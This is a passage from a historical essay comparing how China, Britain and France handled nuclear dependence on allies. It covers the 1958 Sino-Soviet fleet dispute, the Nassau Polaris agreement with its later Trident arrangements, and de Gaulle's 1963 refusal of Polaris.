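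The Chinese leaders were also unclear about what they had requested. On 21 July Zhou told Mao that his telegram had asked for help with nuclear-powered submarines. Ten days later Khrushchev pointed out that the telegram had not mentioned them, and Mao agreed. He blamed Soviet naval advisers for encouraging the Chinese to ask for help.

But Yudin did not invent the whole idea. He told Mao that the Soviet fleet could not easily reach the open ocean from the Black Sea or the Baltic, while China had a long coast with direct access to it. Khrushchev acknowledged on 31 July that he had given Yudin this argument. In his memoirs he recalled that Soviet leaders had considered a base for their submarines on Chinese territory, in exchange for a Chinese base on the Soviet Arctic coast. Yet in Beijing he had assured Mao that nobody had raised the question of a base.

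Khrushchev also told Mao that he had never seen Malinovsky's letter about the radio station and that the party leadership had not discussed it. Pantsov and Pivovarov call this a lie, since Malinovsky had consulted the party's Central Committee before writing. They leave open what Khrushchev told Yudin about the fleet, because no record of his instructions has been found.

The most likely explanation is that Moscow wanted its submarines to operate from the Chinese coast, and Yudin misreported this as a proposal for a fleet that each side would half own. An accurate account might have upset Mao less, but it would still have been a request for a foreign naval presence in peacetime, which Mao also refused. The dispute over the station did not depend on Yudin's wording, because the two defence ministries conducted it in writing. Moscow sent a draft for joint management a month after Peng had ruled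 it out.

Khrushchev later wrote that he had thought all communist navies served one purpose, so it hardly mattered which country paid for or owned an installation. He had underestimated how badly the proposal would look to leaders who remembered foreign bases and concessions. If there was a misunderstanding, this was the larger one, and the meeting in Beijing did not resolve it. In September, during a new crisis over Taiwan, Khrushchev offered to send China bombers that would operate under Chinese command but remain Soviet property with Soviet crews. In the abstract of *Секретные переговоры Н.С. Хрущева с Мао Цзэдуном в июле‒августе 1958 г*, the Russian version of their study, Pantsov and Pivovarov (2024) blame the estrangement partly on Moscow's wish to control the weapons it supplied and partly on Mao, who overestimated how much Moscow needed him.

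### The promise of a sample bomb

Soviet nuclear aid continued at first after China refused joint facilities. On 29 September 1958 the two governments signed a supplementary agreement that set completion dates of 1959 or 1960 for China's nuclear plants. In October Moscow confirmed that it would deliver the teaching model of the bomb. A naval agreement the following February gave China designs and equipment for conventional submarines armed with missiles, although Moscow refused to help with nuclear-powered ones. But relations were cooling. Khrushchev decided in October to reduce trade, and the number of Soviet specialists in China fell by almost half during the year.

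Shen and Xia think the shelling of Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island near the Chinese coast, did more damage than the naval quarrel. China began the shelling in the summer of 1958 without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev then had to declare publicly, twice, that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect China, and he began to doubt whether Mao could be trusted with weapons of his own. A smaller dispute over an American Sidewinder missile made matters worse. The missile, fired by a Taiwanese aircraft, had landed in China without exploding, and Moscow asked for it. The Chinese delayed for months and then handed it over without the sensor that guided it to its target.

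By early 1959 the model bomb and its documents were in sealed railway wagons under guard, but the order to send them never came. Soviet officials had already asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom, rejected it as insecure, and then approved an improved one. On 20 June the Soviet leadership wrote that it would withhold the model for the time being. The *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, explains that Moscow was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and that Western governments might abandon the talks if they learned of the transfer.

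In return, the Soviet leaders offered to keep helping China build a nuclear industry, including the production of bomb material. They said the two parties could reconsider the design data after about two years, when China might be ready to use it, and promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would defend the whole socialist camp in a war. But they warned that once a permanent test ban was in force, a Chinese test might give the West grounds to abandon it. If the test-ban talks had succeeded, China would have had the factories for a bomb and a Soviet promise of protection, but no acceptable way to test a bomb.

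This was closer to the nuclear bargains of later decades than anything Yudin had proposed. China rejected it. In July 1959 Zhou told the officials in charge of the programme that China would start from the beginning and build its own bomb within eight years. The project took the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev meant the letter as a warning and did not yet intend to end all nuclear aid. In September 1959 he was still sending specialists in defence technology. But after he had a heated meeting with Mao that October, Moscow delayed or refused one request after another. By 23 August 1960 the last Soviet specialists had left China's nuclear industry. Of the 30 nuclear projects Moscow had promised to support, nine were complete that September. Nine others had to close for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

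The Soviet withdrawal slowed the programme but did not stop it, because Moscow had already supplied enough for China to continue alone. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without that earlier help. The withdrawal also gave China a reason to continue alone. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model bomb a blunder, because it came too late to prevent a Chinese weapon and deprived Moscow of its leverage.

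### From the test ban to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China had not always opposed agreements to limit nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* describes how Beijing publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, partly in return for aid, while working on its own bomb. Once the aid stopped, China had much less reason to defer to Moscow on disarmament.

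In August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three had already tested their weapons, while China was a little over a year from its first explosion. On 15 August the Chinese government responded with a statement that disclosed the agreement of October 1957 and said Moscow had "unilaterally" torn up its promise of a sample bomb. The statement is reproduced in *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* (1965). *The Strange Story of Russia and China’s 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up*, in The National Interest, reports that Zhou also wrote to foreign governments proposing that all the world's leaders meet to agree on the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons.

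The Chinese objection had substance, because a test ban would have kept China from getting its first bomb while the three signatories gave up only some improvements to their arsenals. Complete prohibition, which China proposed instead, would at least have treated every state alike. The proposal was also convenient for a government that had no bomb to give up and could be sure the others would refuse. The Soviet Union had done much the same in 1946, when it demanded immediate abolition while building its own bomb.

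China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. It repeated the call for a world summit and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The explosion alarmed India, which had lost a border war to China two years earlier.

When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, Beijing denounced it as a scheme by the United States and the Soviet Union to preserve their nuclear monopoly. Beijing had taken no part in drafting the treaty, because the Nationalist government on Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. Yet China had tested a bomb early enough to qualify as one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, so it could have joined and kept its arsenal.

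China stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until March 1992, when it joined as a nuclear-weapon state. Because it joined on the privileged side of an unequal treaty, its accession does not show that it would ever have accepted the lower rank. The long delay also suggests that China was not simply seeking recognition. It could have taken its place among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states two decades earlier, but for most of that time it preferred to keep criticising the treaty.

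### Threat, control and distrust

The American threat best explains China's decision to build a bomb. Chinese leaders approved the programme during a crisis in which Washington had threatened them with nuclear attack, and they had recently fought American troops in Korea. Debs and Monteiro's theory fits this part of the history well. The Soviet alliance gave China some protection while it was still building its laboratories, but Mao could not count on Moscow to risk war over Taiwan. Khrushchev promised nuclear protection in 1954, 1958 and 1959, but this did not persuade Mao to do without a bomb.

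Mao refused joint facilities because he objected to a permanent Soviet share in Chinese defences during peacetime, when the Soviet Union could use it to influence China. He was prepared to open every port to Soviet submarines if war broke out. The American threat cannot explain his refusal. Soviet submarines on the Chinese coast would have been aimed mainly at the United States, so a government concerned only with American power should have welcomed them.

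The dates suggest that Soviet unreliability was not why China started its weapons programme. Moscow broke its promise in 1959, more than four years after the Chinese leadership had approved the programme and a year after Mao had refused the joint fleet. The breach made China more determined to have an independent bomb, but did not create that wish. It also turned a private grievance into a public one. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* ranks Moscow's refusal to help China become a nuclear power among the most important causes of the split between the two countries.

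Mao may have expected Moscow to let him down, but the fear he expressed in 1958 was mostly of interference. After Yudin's first visit, he told his doctor that the Soviet leaders wanted to control China and were "trying to tie our hands and feet". Fearon's commitment problem explains part of this fear, since a foreign power that owns half a fleet can demand more later, and Port Arthur was a precedent. But Khrushchev had returned Port Arthur and dissolved the joint companies, which should have reassured Mao if he had feared only later demands. Mao's reasoning also implied that even a fully dependable supplier would be a danger. He told Yudin that China would be worse off if Moscow granted all its requests, because a refusal would force China to work harder.

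Sovereignty therefore explains the refusals of 1958 better than the other two causes. The strongest evidence is China's decision to pay more for a station that the Soviet navy could still use. Mao also demanded a right to operate on Soviet territory that he thought China might never use, which suggests that equal standing mattered to him apart from any military advantage. His speeches to Yudin are weaker evidence than they seem, because he intended Khrushchev to hear every word, had a tape recorder brought in for the second meeting, and gave Yudin the impression that the Chinese had been collecting complaints in advance. His note of 7 June is stronger evidence because he wrote it for his colleagues, though in it he states the demand without explaining it.

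Domestic politics is harder to judge. Mao said that he could not explain a jointly owned navy to the Chinese people. Zhou told Yudin that the party leadership had agreed unanimously, but we cannot tell from this what the others would have chosen without Mao. Zhou had earlier welcomed the radio stations, so a different leader might have been more relaxed about the terms.

A decade later, the Soviet Union had become the threat. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) recounts that after border clashes in 1969, Mao feared a Soviet nuclear strike and told the army to prepare for an early and large-scale war. He still kept China's arsenal small, seeing little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". China had refused to let the Soviet Union own part of its defences or decide whether it could have a bomb, but it lived for decades with far fewer weapons than either superpower.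 The review attributes the small arsenal to China's poverty and the size of the gap, so the arsenal is weak evidence that Chinese leaders would have been content to stay behind once they could afford to catch up.

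## Britain: accepting American missiles after Nassau

Mao would not let an ally own part of China's defences. Four years later Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, agreed to build Britain's nuclear force around an ally's missile, and later governments have kept the arrangement. Macmillan was in a stronger position than Mao because Britain already had its own warheads and bombers, but it lacked a way to deliver the warheads once those bombers became obsolete.

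### The loss of Skybolt

Britain had spent about £60 million on its own long-range missile, Blue Streak. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) records Macmillan's explanation to President Kennedy, on 19 December 1962, of why Britain gave it up. On a small, crowded island the missile would have had to stand near towns, so he had told President Eisenhower that Britain would drop it if it could get something else. In 1960 Eisenhower offered Skybolt, a ballistic missile launched from a bomber in flight, which would have kept the British bombers useful into the early 1970s. Eisenhower wanted a base for American submarines in return, and Britain gave him Holy Loch in Scotland.

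By late 1962 Kennedy had decided to cancel Skybolt. The missile was late and over budget, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put its operational reliability at only 20 to 30 per cent. The United States could do without Skybolt because it had other weapons, including the submarine-launched Polaris missile. Britain had given up Blue Streak, its own missile, and had no comparable alternative. Macmillan told Kennedy that he himself was "terribly to blame" and should have continued with Blue Streak.

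### The bargain at Nassau

Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, from 18 to 21 December. McNamara had earlier planned to let Britain finish Skybolt at its own expense, which was one of three alternatives listed in the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962). Kennedy now offered to pay half of the roughly $200 million needed to finish it. He said Britain would get a system worth about $500 million for $100 million. He also offered Hound Dog, another missile carried by bombers. Macmillan declined both offers. His defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, pointed out that the public now knew Skybolt would be late, expensive and unreliable, which made it hard to defend in Parliament.

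Macmillan wanted to buy Polaris missiles, but Kennedy feared that selling them to Britain while refusing France would damage relations with the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and lead other allies to expect help too. George Ball, a senior State Department official, wanted a multilateral force in which sailors from several NATO countries would serve together and no country could withdraw its contribution. The British foreign secretary, Lord Home, said that a force with fifteen fingers on the trigger was impossible. Macmillan preferred a joint force of national units, each controlled by the government that supplied it.

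On 20 December, Kennedy and Macmillan argued over the wording of the agreement. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day, Macmillan asked what seven or eight British units could add to an arsenal already big enough to blow up the world. He said Britain wanted them partly to keep up with the Joneses, and did not want to be "just a clown, or a satellite". He also gave security reasons, citing Khrushchev's nuclear threats during the Suez crisis and an Iraqi threat to Kuwait. Kennedy replied drily that he assumed Britain did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Iraq's leader. The American draft did not give Macmillan what he called "a British force", so he said he would prefer no agreement and insisted on the words "supreme national interest".

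Macmillan secured Polaris missiles in the statement of 21 December, reproduced in CVCE's *Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (1962). The United States would supply the missiles without warheads, "on a continuing basis", and Britain would build the submarines and provide the warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO, which would plan its targets. It would also make the force available for a multilateral force, to which the United States would contribute at least as many weapons. Britain would use its missiles for the defence of the alliance "in all circumstances", except where the British government decided that supreme national interests were at stake.

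The exception left that decision to London alone, since it neither defined a supreme national interest nor required Britain to consult anyone. But both leaders also promised their best efforts to create the multilateral force, without saying whether its crews would be mixed. This vagueness let each government describe the deal differently. On 12 February 1963 Macmillan told the House of Commons that the deterrent belonged to the alliance for broad purposes but that every sovereign state kept the right to use its own weapons in an extreme national need (Hansard). The same day, the Australian diplomat Rowland predicted in *Minute from Rowland to Barwick* (1963) that Washington would keep trying to "submerge" the British and French forces in a NATO one. NATO governments never agreed on a fleet with mixed crews, and Washington dropped the idea in the mid-1960s. De Gaulle had by then refused a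 similar offer of Polaris.

### Why London accepted

Macmillan was willing to accept some limits on Britain's nuclear force in return for a better missile. The statement attached no NATO condition to Skybolt, which Kennedy described as a way for Britain to continue its national deterrent. Polaris came with assignment to NATO and a public commitment to a multilateral force, but Macmillan chose it because it worked and would last longer. He still threatened to leave without a deal if he lost the right to use it independently. The threat may have been a bluff, since Britain had no other missile, but Kennedy gave way without testing it.

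A British missile would also have taken years and cost far more. Under the sales agreement that followed, Britain paid the normal production price plus 5 per cent towards research and development, most of which American taxpayers had already financed. France later developed its own missiles, and the House of Commons Defence Committee heard in 2006 that this had cost the French defence budget significantly more, according to the text of the committee's report at the Acronym Institute.

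The long partnership made the deal easier to trust, though its record was mixed. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and Macmillan compared the two countries' nuclear relationship to a "founder company". But Congress had cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Washington had just cancelled the missile for which Britain had given up its own. Fearon's argument about broken promises may explain why Britain still accepted the deal. If Washington stopped supplying missiles, Britain would still have its warheads, its submarines and the missiles already on board, so it did not need to trust the Americans as much as a state that had disarmed would.

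Macmillan's remarks at Nassau are some of the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a leader wanted nuclear weapons partly for standing. He was bargaining, so he may have exaggerated the stakes for British pride. But he gained nothing by admitting that a British nuclear force would add little to Western defence, which makes that admission more believable. He also said that nuclear weapons would make other governments listen to Britain's advice, so he valued standing partly for the influence it would bring. Later British inquiries were less convinced. The Defence Committee found no consensus in 2006 that influence was itself a reason to keep the weapons, and The Conversation reports that in 2014 a cross-party commission rejected the claim that Britain's global status depended on them.

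### From Polaris to Trident

The UK government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), signed on 6 April, turned the Nassau statement into a contract. The United States would provide missiles, launching equipment, fire control and navigation systems, spare parts, training and the use of its test ranges. It would also supply the technical documents Britain needed to maintain the equipment and, where necessary, make items for repairs. Britain could not pass any of this to a third country without American consent, which would have limited any later nuclear partnership with France. The agreement has no expiry date or article on termination.

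The first British Polaris submarine began patrols in 1968, and since April 1969 Britain has always had at least one armed submarine at sea. When the missiles aged, Britain bought American ones again. An exchange of notes in October 1982, published in the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1983), extended the 1963 agreement to Trident II by making its references to Polaris also cover the new missile. Britain agreed to contribute $116 million, at 1982 prices, towards the missile's development. The submarines that carry Trident entered service in 1994.

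### How independent the force is

British governments call Britain's nuclear force "operationally independent", while critics call it dependent on the United States. They are often describing different things, because a government can control the firing of a missile that it cannot maintain. In 2006 the Defence Committee drew this distinction between independence of operation and independence of acquisition.

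The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026) states that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told the Commons in February 2026 that this holds even if Britain deploys them as part of a NATO response, according to Westminster Brief. Critics such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND, 2026) point out that the American company General Dynamics is responsible for fire control on British and American submarines, and that Lockheed Martin developed the navigation subsystem for Britain's next class. But American equipment would give Washington a veto only if the missiles could not fire without a code or signal that the Americans controlled.

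Political pressure is a more serious limit. In *The Future of Britain's WMD* (2006), Dan Plesch cites Admiral Raymond Lygo, who had directed the modernisation of the navy's strategic systems and expected the nuclear relationship to keep tying Britain to American policy. Even a prime minister who was free to fire the missiles could be reluctant to defy the United States, because its government services them.

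It is largely agreed that Britain maintains its own submarines and makes its own warheads, but that the submarines must return regularly to King's Bay, in the US state of Georgia, where their American missiles are serviced or replaced. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) likewise finds that the system depends on the United States for maintenance. Sources disagree about who owns the missiles. CND describes them as leased and Dombey, in *Britain’s Nuclear Subservience*, says Britain rents them, while the 1982 notes describe a sale. Even if Britain owns the missiles, that would be of limited use in a dispute with the United States if they could be serviced only in Georgia.

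Britain's warheads also depend partly on the United States. In *英国持续推进核力量建设*, an article for the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily*, Guo Xiaobing (2026) points out that Britain's next warhead, Astraea, will use the same re-entry body as an American warhead. Britain also relies on American sites for some nuclear experiments.

The best-known estimate of how long Britain's nuclear capability would last if the United States withdrew all cooperation comes from the Trident Commission. In its 2014 report, the commission judged that the capability would probably have a life expectancy "measured in months rather than years", as quoted in a press report preserved by News Sniffer. Its members included former defence secretaries from both main parties, a former foreign secretary and a former chief of the defence staff, according to BASIC's *The Trident Commission*.

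This is the judgement of well-informed people, but it is untested and assumes a complete break. If Washington stopped only servicing the missiles, Britain could keep using those already at sea and draw on its spares and technical documents, though confidence in them would fall as they aged. The UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* accepts this long-term reliance and defends only Britain's freedom to operate the system in the short term. On that reading, Britain could fire its missiles tomorrow without American permission, but it probably could not keep the force going for long without American help.

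### Decisions since 2024

Britain has recently made this dependence more permanent. The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 lets Britain and the United States exchange nuclear materials, equipment and secret information. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive such agreement the United States has with any country. The part covering transfers of materials and equipment had to be renewed every ten years and was due to lapse at the end of 2024. In July 2024 the two governments signed an amendment that removed the deadline (UK government, *Amendment to the Agreement*, 2024). It took effect on 14 November, according to the ECU library catalog.

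The UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the cooperation has greatly reduced British costs while leaving the deterrent operationally independent. According to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*, seven members of Parliament objected that the extension broke both countries' NPT obligations. Neither country can now end the transfers by letting them expire. But the amended text still provides for termination, and it leaves disagreements to consultation between the two governments, so Britain could not take a breach to any court.

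In June 2025 Britain also announced that it would buy at least 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission. In a crisis, British pilots could carry American bombs, which would stay under American control. The government describes this role as separate from the national deterrent. A month later Britain and France declared that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated.

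The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, allocates £47 billion to submarines and £13 billion to warheads over four years. It promises to start defining what will follow the next class of submarines, and sets aside £1.7 billion to explore making reactor fuel for the navy in Britain again. Its nuclear chapter does not propose a British missile. In March the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, had urged the government to build one instead of leasing more from the United States. According to Dombey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer replied that Davey did not know how much his plan would cost or how it would work.

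### Whether Britain accepted second place

Britain gave up the ability to make its own long-range missiles, which the United States kept, and has depended on American supply for more than sixty years. In that sense it accepted junior status. British governments of both main parties found this dependence tolerable, partly because few people would notice it unless the two countries fell out.

Britain was never asked to give up the bomb. The Nassau deal made its force stronger than it would otherwise have been, and the NPT later gave Britain the same legal status as the United States. Washington came closest to asking for the British deterrent itself with Ball's plan for a force with mixed crews and no right of withdrawal, which Macmillan's government rejected. So Macmillan's willingness to buy missiles is weak evidence that a state would give up its weapons in exchange for benefits or protection.

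Britain was also buying from an ally. A state whose main rival is the supplier would have to expect that supplies might stop in the very crisis it needed them for. Guo warns that even for Britain, a serious split with Washington would expose how fragile a force of British submarines and American missiles is.

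## France: refusing the same missiles

Kennedy offered France the missiles that Macmillan had accepted at Nassau, and de Gaulle publicly rejected them less than four weeks later. Since 1958 he had been asking Washington for a share in decisions about the West's nuclear weapons, and the missiles would not have given him one.

### The three-power proposal of 1958

De Gaulle inherited the French bomb programme when he returned to power in June 1958. An earlier government had already set a deadline of 1960 for the first nuclear test. On 17 September he sent Eisenhower a memorandum, with a copy to Macmillan (*Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower*, 1958). In it he complained that NATO's members shared the risks of war without sharing the decisions that might lead to one. American and British troops had landed in Lebanon and Jordan that July, and the United States was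 involved in a new crisis over Taiwan.

De Gaulle proposed an organisation in which the United States, Britain and France would jointly decide questions of world security. It would also draw up strategic plans, including plans for using nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. France would not expand its role in NATO until the organisation existed. Historians call the proposal a "directorate", though de Gaulle did not use the word.

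Eisenhower replied on 20 October that the allies could not adopt a system that seemed to settle other countries' vital interests without them. The political scientist Goodman (1967) recalls in *de Gaulle's NATO policy in perspective* that senior West German officials bitterly denounced the idea of two classes of membership, since their country supplied more troops to NATO than any other European ally. De Gaulle was asking Germany and Italy to accept the kind of lower rank he resented for France.

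Washington did offer talks, and in early 1959 ambassadors and officers from the three countries discussed the Far East and Africa. This was too little for de Gaulle. Dillon admitted in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* that the United States was "unwilling or unable to meet fully" de Gaulle's demands. In June 1960 de Gaulle asked for an equal voice in decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, which would have given France a veto over the American arsenal. Eisenhower instead offered a three-power military committee, and asked why France had been absent from the planning talks on Africa for a year and a half.

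Later that August, Eisenhower wrote in *Letter From President Eisenhower to President de Gaulle* that he could not follow French thinking. De Gaulle rejected NATO's integrated command because it deprived France of its national identity, yet he wanted a close union with Britain and the United States. Eisenhower thought these positions were incompatible, but they are consistent if de Gaulle's aim was to share in commanding the alliance without being under anyone's command. Dulles (1959), in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, had noted after reading a record of de Gaulle's talks with the British foreign secretary that de Gaulle resented NATO for in effect putting France under American control while American forces remained entirely independent.

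### What Kennedy offered

Kennedy sent his offer of Polaris missiles from Nassau. On 29 December 1962 he explained it to the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, while the two had lunch alone on Kennedy's yacht at Palm Beach. Two days later, Alphand reported the conversation to the French foreign minister in a secret telegram, *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville* (Alphand, 1962).

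Kennedy called the proposal an "opening" for discussion. The submarines would have entirely French crews and would not need foreign radio systems. If France's paramount interests were in danger, the crews would follow only French orders. He said that if France acted alone in a crisis like Suez and the Soviet Union threatened it with missiles, France could decide to use Polaris against Moscow or Kiev. France could also keep building its own nuclear weapons, although Kennedy doubted that it could afford both programmes.

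The multilateral force was the vaguest part of the offer. Kennedy did not know who would command it or who would decide to fire. He hoped it would discourage Germany and others from seeking nuclear weapons by giving them the impression that they already had some at their disposal. Alphand did not believe this would satisfy them for long.

France also lacked most of what it needed to use the missiles. Time's *France* reported in January 1963 that French warheads weighed 1,543 pounds, twice what a Polaris could carry, and that France would need American help to shrink them and to design the submarines. Britain needed neither kind of help. American officials described the French terms as only "similar" to the British ones because identical terms would have required drastic changes in American law. Kennedy acknowledged the warhead problem to Alphand, who came away thinking Washington might drop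 its long refusal to cooperate with France on nuclear weapons.

Alphand also felt that Kennedy very much wanted de Gaulle to put off a decision until the two governments had discussed the offer thoroughly. In his first reply, de Gaulle called the proposal interesting and important. The American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, flew back to Paris to tell him there was ample room for negotiation.

### The press conference of 14 January 1963

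De Gaulle gave his answer at the Élysée Palace before some 800 journalists. Courrière (1963) introduced long extracts on Radio Luxembourg in *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle*. De Gaulle began with the principle that France must have its own national defence. He accepted that a country like France could not fight a great modern war alone and needed allies. But he said a great people must also keep control of itself and the means to defend that control, because alliances "have no absolute virtue".

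He then questioned whether the United States would fight a nuclear war for Europe. When Soviet weapons could not reach America, he argued, Washington could protect Europe at little risk to itself, but now each superpower could inflict terrible and perhaps fatal destruction on the other. Nobody, particularly in America, could say whether, where, when or how far the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe. De Gaulle still called those weapons the essential guarantee of world peace and praised Kennedy's determination over Cuba three months earlier.

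His objections to the missiles themselves were more practical. France had neither submarines to launch them nor thermonuclear warheads to arm them, and the war and the German occupation had set back its atomic work. He argued that by the time France had both, Polaris might be out of date and France would probably have missiles of its own. France did have its own missiles when its first missile submarine went on patrol in January 1972, but he was too pessimistic about Polaris, which Britain kept in service into the 1990s.

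De Gaulle's last objection was to putting French weapons into a multilateral force under foreign command. France might keep a theoretical right to take them back in an emergency, but he doubted that it could exercise the right in the middle of a nuclear war, because the force would depend on complex communications and obligations, and removing one part might paralyse the rest. Kennedy had tried to meet this objection by telling Alphand that French submarines could operate without foreign radio. De Gaulle did not mention that assurance. He said he was discussing the agreement only because its terms had been published.

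### Britain, NATO and the break of 1966

At the same press conference de Gaulle ruled out early British entry to the European Economic Community (EEC), the trading bloc of six countries that later became the European Union. He gave mostly economic reasons, such as Britain's cheap food imports and its ties to the Commonwealth. On 28 January France adjourned the negotiations, and they collapsed the next day.

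The missile deal probably did not cause the veto. Steininger's *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*, a study based on British files, shows that the French had been obstructing the talks for months. At Rambouillet on 15 and 16 December, before Nassau, de Gaulle was already so discouraging that the British ambassador soon thought a veto possible. But French officials later repeatedly cited Nassau as proof of British double-dealing. London had tried to use nuclear help as an inducement. Macintyre's *France was offered deal on Polaris to remove EEC veto* (1994) describes a telegram of 2 January authorising the ambassador to offer nuclear cooperation once the EEC talks had succeeded. The ambassador feared that de Gaulle would "swallow any bait we offer him without taking the hook".

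De Gaulle began loosening France's ties to NATO's command in 1959, when he withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from it. In February 1965 the State Department's intelligence chief, Hughes (1965), reported that he would probably speed this up if West Germany joined an allied nuclear force. That force was never created, but in March 1966 de Gaulle still told President Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated command and that foreign forces must leave French soil or come under French control. NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Belgium.

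France remained a member of the alliance. The North Atlantic Treaty still committed the other members to help France if it was attacked, French troops stayed in West Germany, and French and NATO commanders planned how to fight together. France returned to the integrated command in 2009 but has never joined NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

### Outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

France had tested a bomb in 1960, so it could have joined the NPT in 1968 as a nuclear-weapon state, but it declined. French diplomats objected that the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons without making the existing powers disarm. But France announced at the United Nations that it would behave exactly as the treaty's members did.

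This gave France most of the treaty's benefits without signing it. France kept its weapons, other states still promised not to build any, and it avoided endorsing a text that the United States and the Soviet Union had largely written. France interpreted its own promise loosely at first. In the 1970s French companies agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The treaty allowed such sales under safeguards, but plutonium can also be used in bombs, and both deals collapsed under American pressure.

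France joined the NPT in August 1992, five months after China. The Cold War had ended, and inspectors had just uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Both countries joined as nuclear-weapon states, so neither accession is evidence that they would have accepted the lower rank. Refusing in 1968 was also much easier for France than for a state without a bomb, because nobody was asking France to give anything up.

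### Three readings of the refusal

De Gaulle's doubts about American protection explain why he wanted a French bomb, as Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict, but they explain much less about why he refused a missile to carry it. According to Kennedy, France could have fired Polaris at Moscow on its own, so the missile would have given France the insurance it needed against American desertion.

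De Gaulle may still have feared that Washington would stop supplying the missiles, especially just after it had cancelled Skybolt. But he did not avoid American equipment altogether. France bought twelve American tanker aircraft to refuel its nuclear bombers, which entered service in 1964. In the early 1970s his successor accepted secret American help with French missiles. Unlike the Polaris offer, neither arrangement required France to assign its forces to NATO, which suggests that the conditions attached to Polaris mattered more than the supplier.

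Most accounts that focus on de Gaulle's pride understate the argument that Polaris was useless to France. France lacked warheads for the missiles, so they would have sat unused for years, and paying for them would have taken money from the French programme. Yet this was also the easiest problem to negotiate over. A government that wanted the missiles would have asked what help was available. De Gaulle refused them sixteen days after Kennedy had signalled that almost everything was open to negotiation.

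Later American hints did not change de Gaulle's mind. In June 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Bohlen told the French foreign minister that the United States might discuss technical help if France joined a test ban and thereby gave up some advances. Time's *Cold War* reported that summer that Washington would share nuclear know-how if France accepted some form of multilateral deterrent. France did neither, though these were not firm offers and Washington was divided. In August, Ball (1963) told Kennedy in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* that helping the French programme was against American interests. De Gaulle may have doubted that Congress would ever approve the help.

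Eisenhower came to favour rank as the explanation for de Gaulle's refusal. Goodman quotes his later recollection that he had offered de Gaulle high-level planning with Britain in London, but that de Gaulle had wanted public recognition of France as a great power: "It was all or nothing with him." De Gaulle's biographer David Schoenbrun believed that even a veto over American nuclear weapons would not have satisfied him unless a formal institution confirmed it. This can't be checked because Eisenhower never offered the veto. Eisenhower's recollection also overstated his own generosity. A seat in a public directorate would have given France real power as well as prestige.

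The Polaris offer is a better test, because it gave France formal terms close to Britain's. Goodman says de Gaulle had vowed to win at least equal status with Britain, and if he had wanted only that, he might have accepted. But he objected to assigning his force to NATO, as Britain had agreed to do when it accepted the missiles. He was also being invited to join an agreement that two other governments had written without him. Rohan Mukherjee argues that rising powers judge an institution by its procedures, which fits this complaint, although France was hardly a rising power in 1963.

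National control therefore explains the refusal best, and the practical objections made refusing easy. Rank is harder to separate from control here than it was for Mao, who paid more for a radio station so that the Soviet Union would not own a share of it. De Gaulle's personality affected the timing and manner of the refusal. On 11 January his foreign minister assured the British that nothing would prevent their entry to the EEC, and three days later de Gaulle blocked it. But de Gaulle did not start the bomb programme, and later presidents kept French nuclear forces outside NATO, even François Mitterrand, who had opposed the force while de Gaulle was in office.

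### Protection that Washington could not withdraw

France could reject NATO's command at little risk because a Soviet invasion would first have had to get through West Germany and the several hundred thousand American troops stationed there. Washington could not easily punish France by withdrawing that protection, since doing so would have exposed West Germany too. Eisenhower had warned de Gaulle in 1960 that a return to separate national forces would compel American troops to go home, but when France left the command six years later, the troops in Germany stayed.

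A state without such neighbours and allies can still refuse, but it takes a greater risk. China refused its ally, and by 1969 it faced a hostile Soviet Union alone. France's refusal is therefore poor evidence of what an unprotected state would do, especially if the offer came from its main rival. Such a state would have more reason to distrust the terms and more to lose by rejecting them.

### France's offer to its own allies

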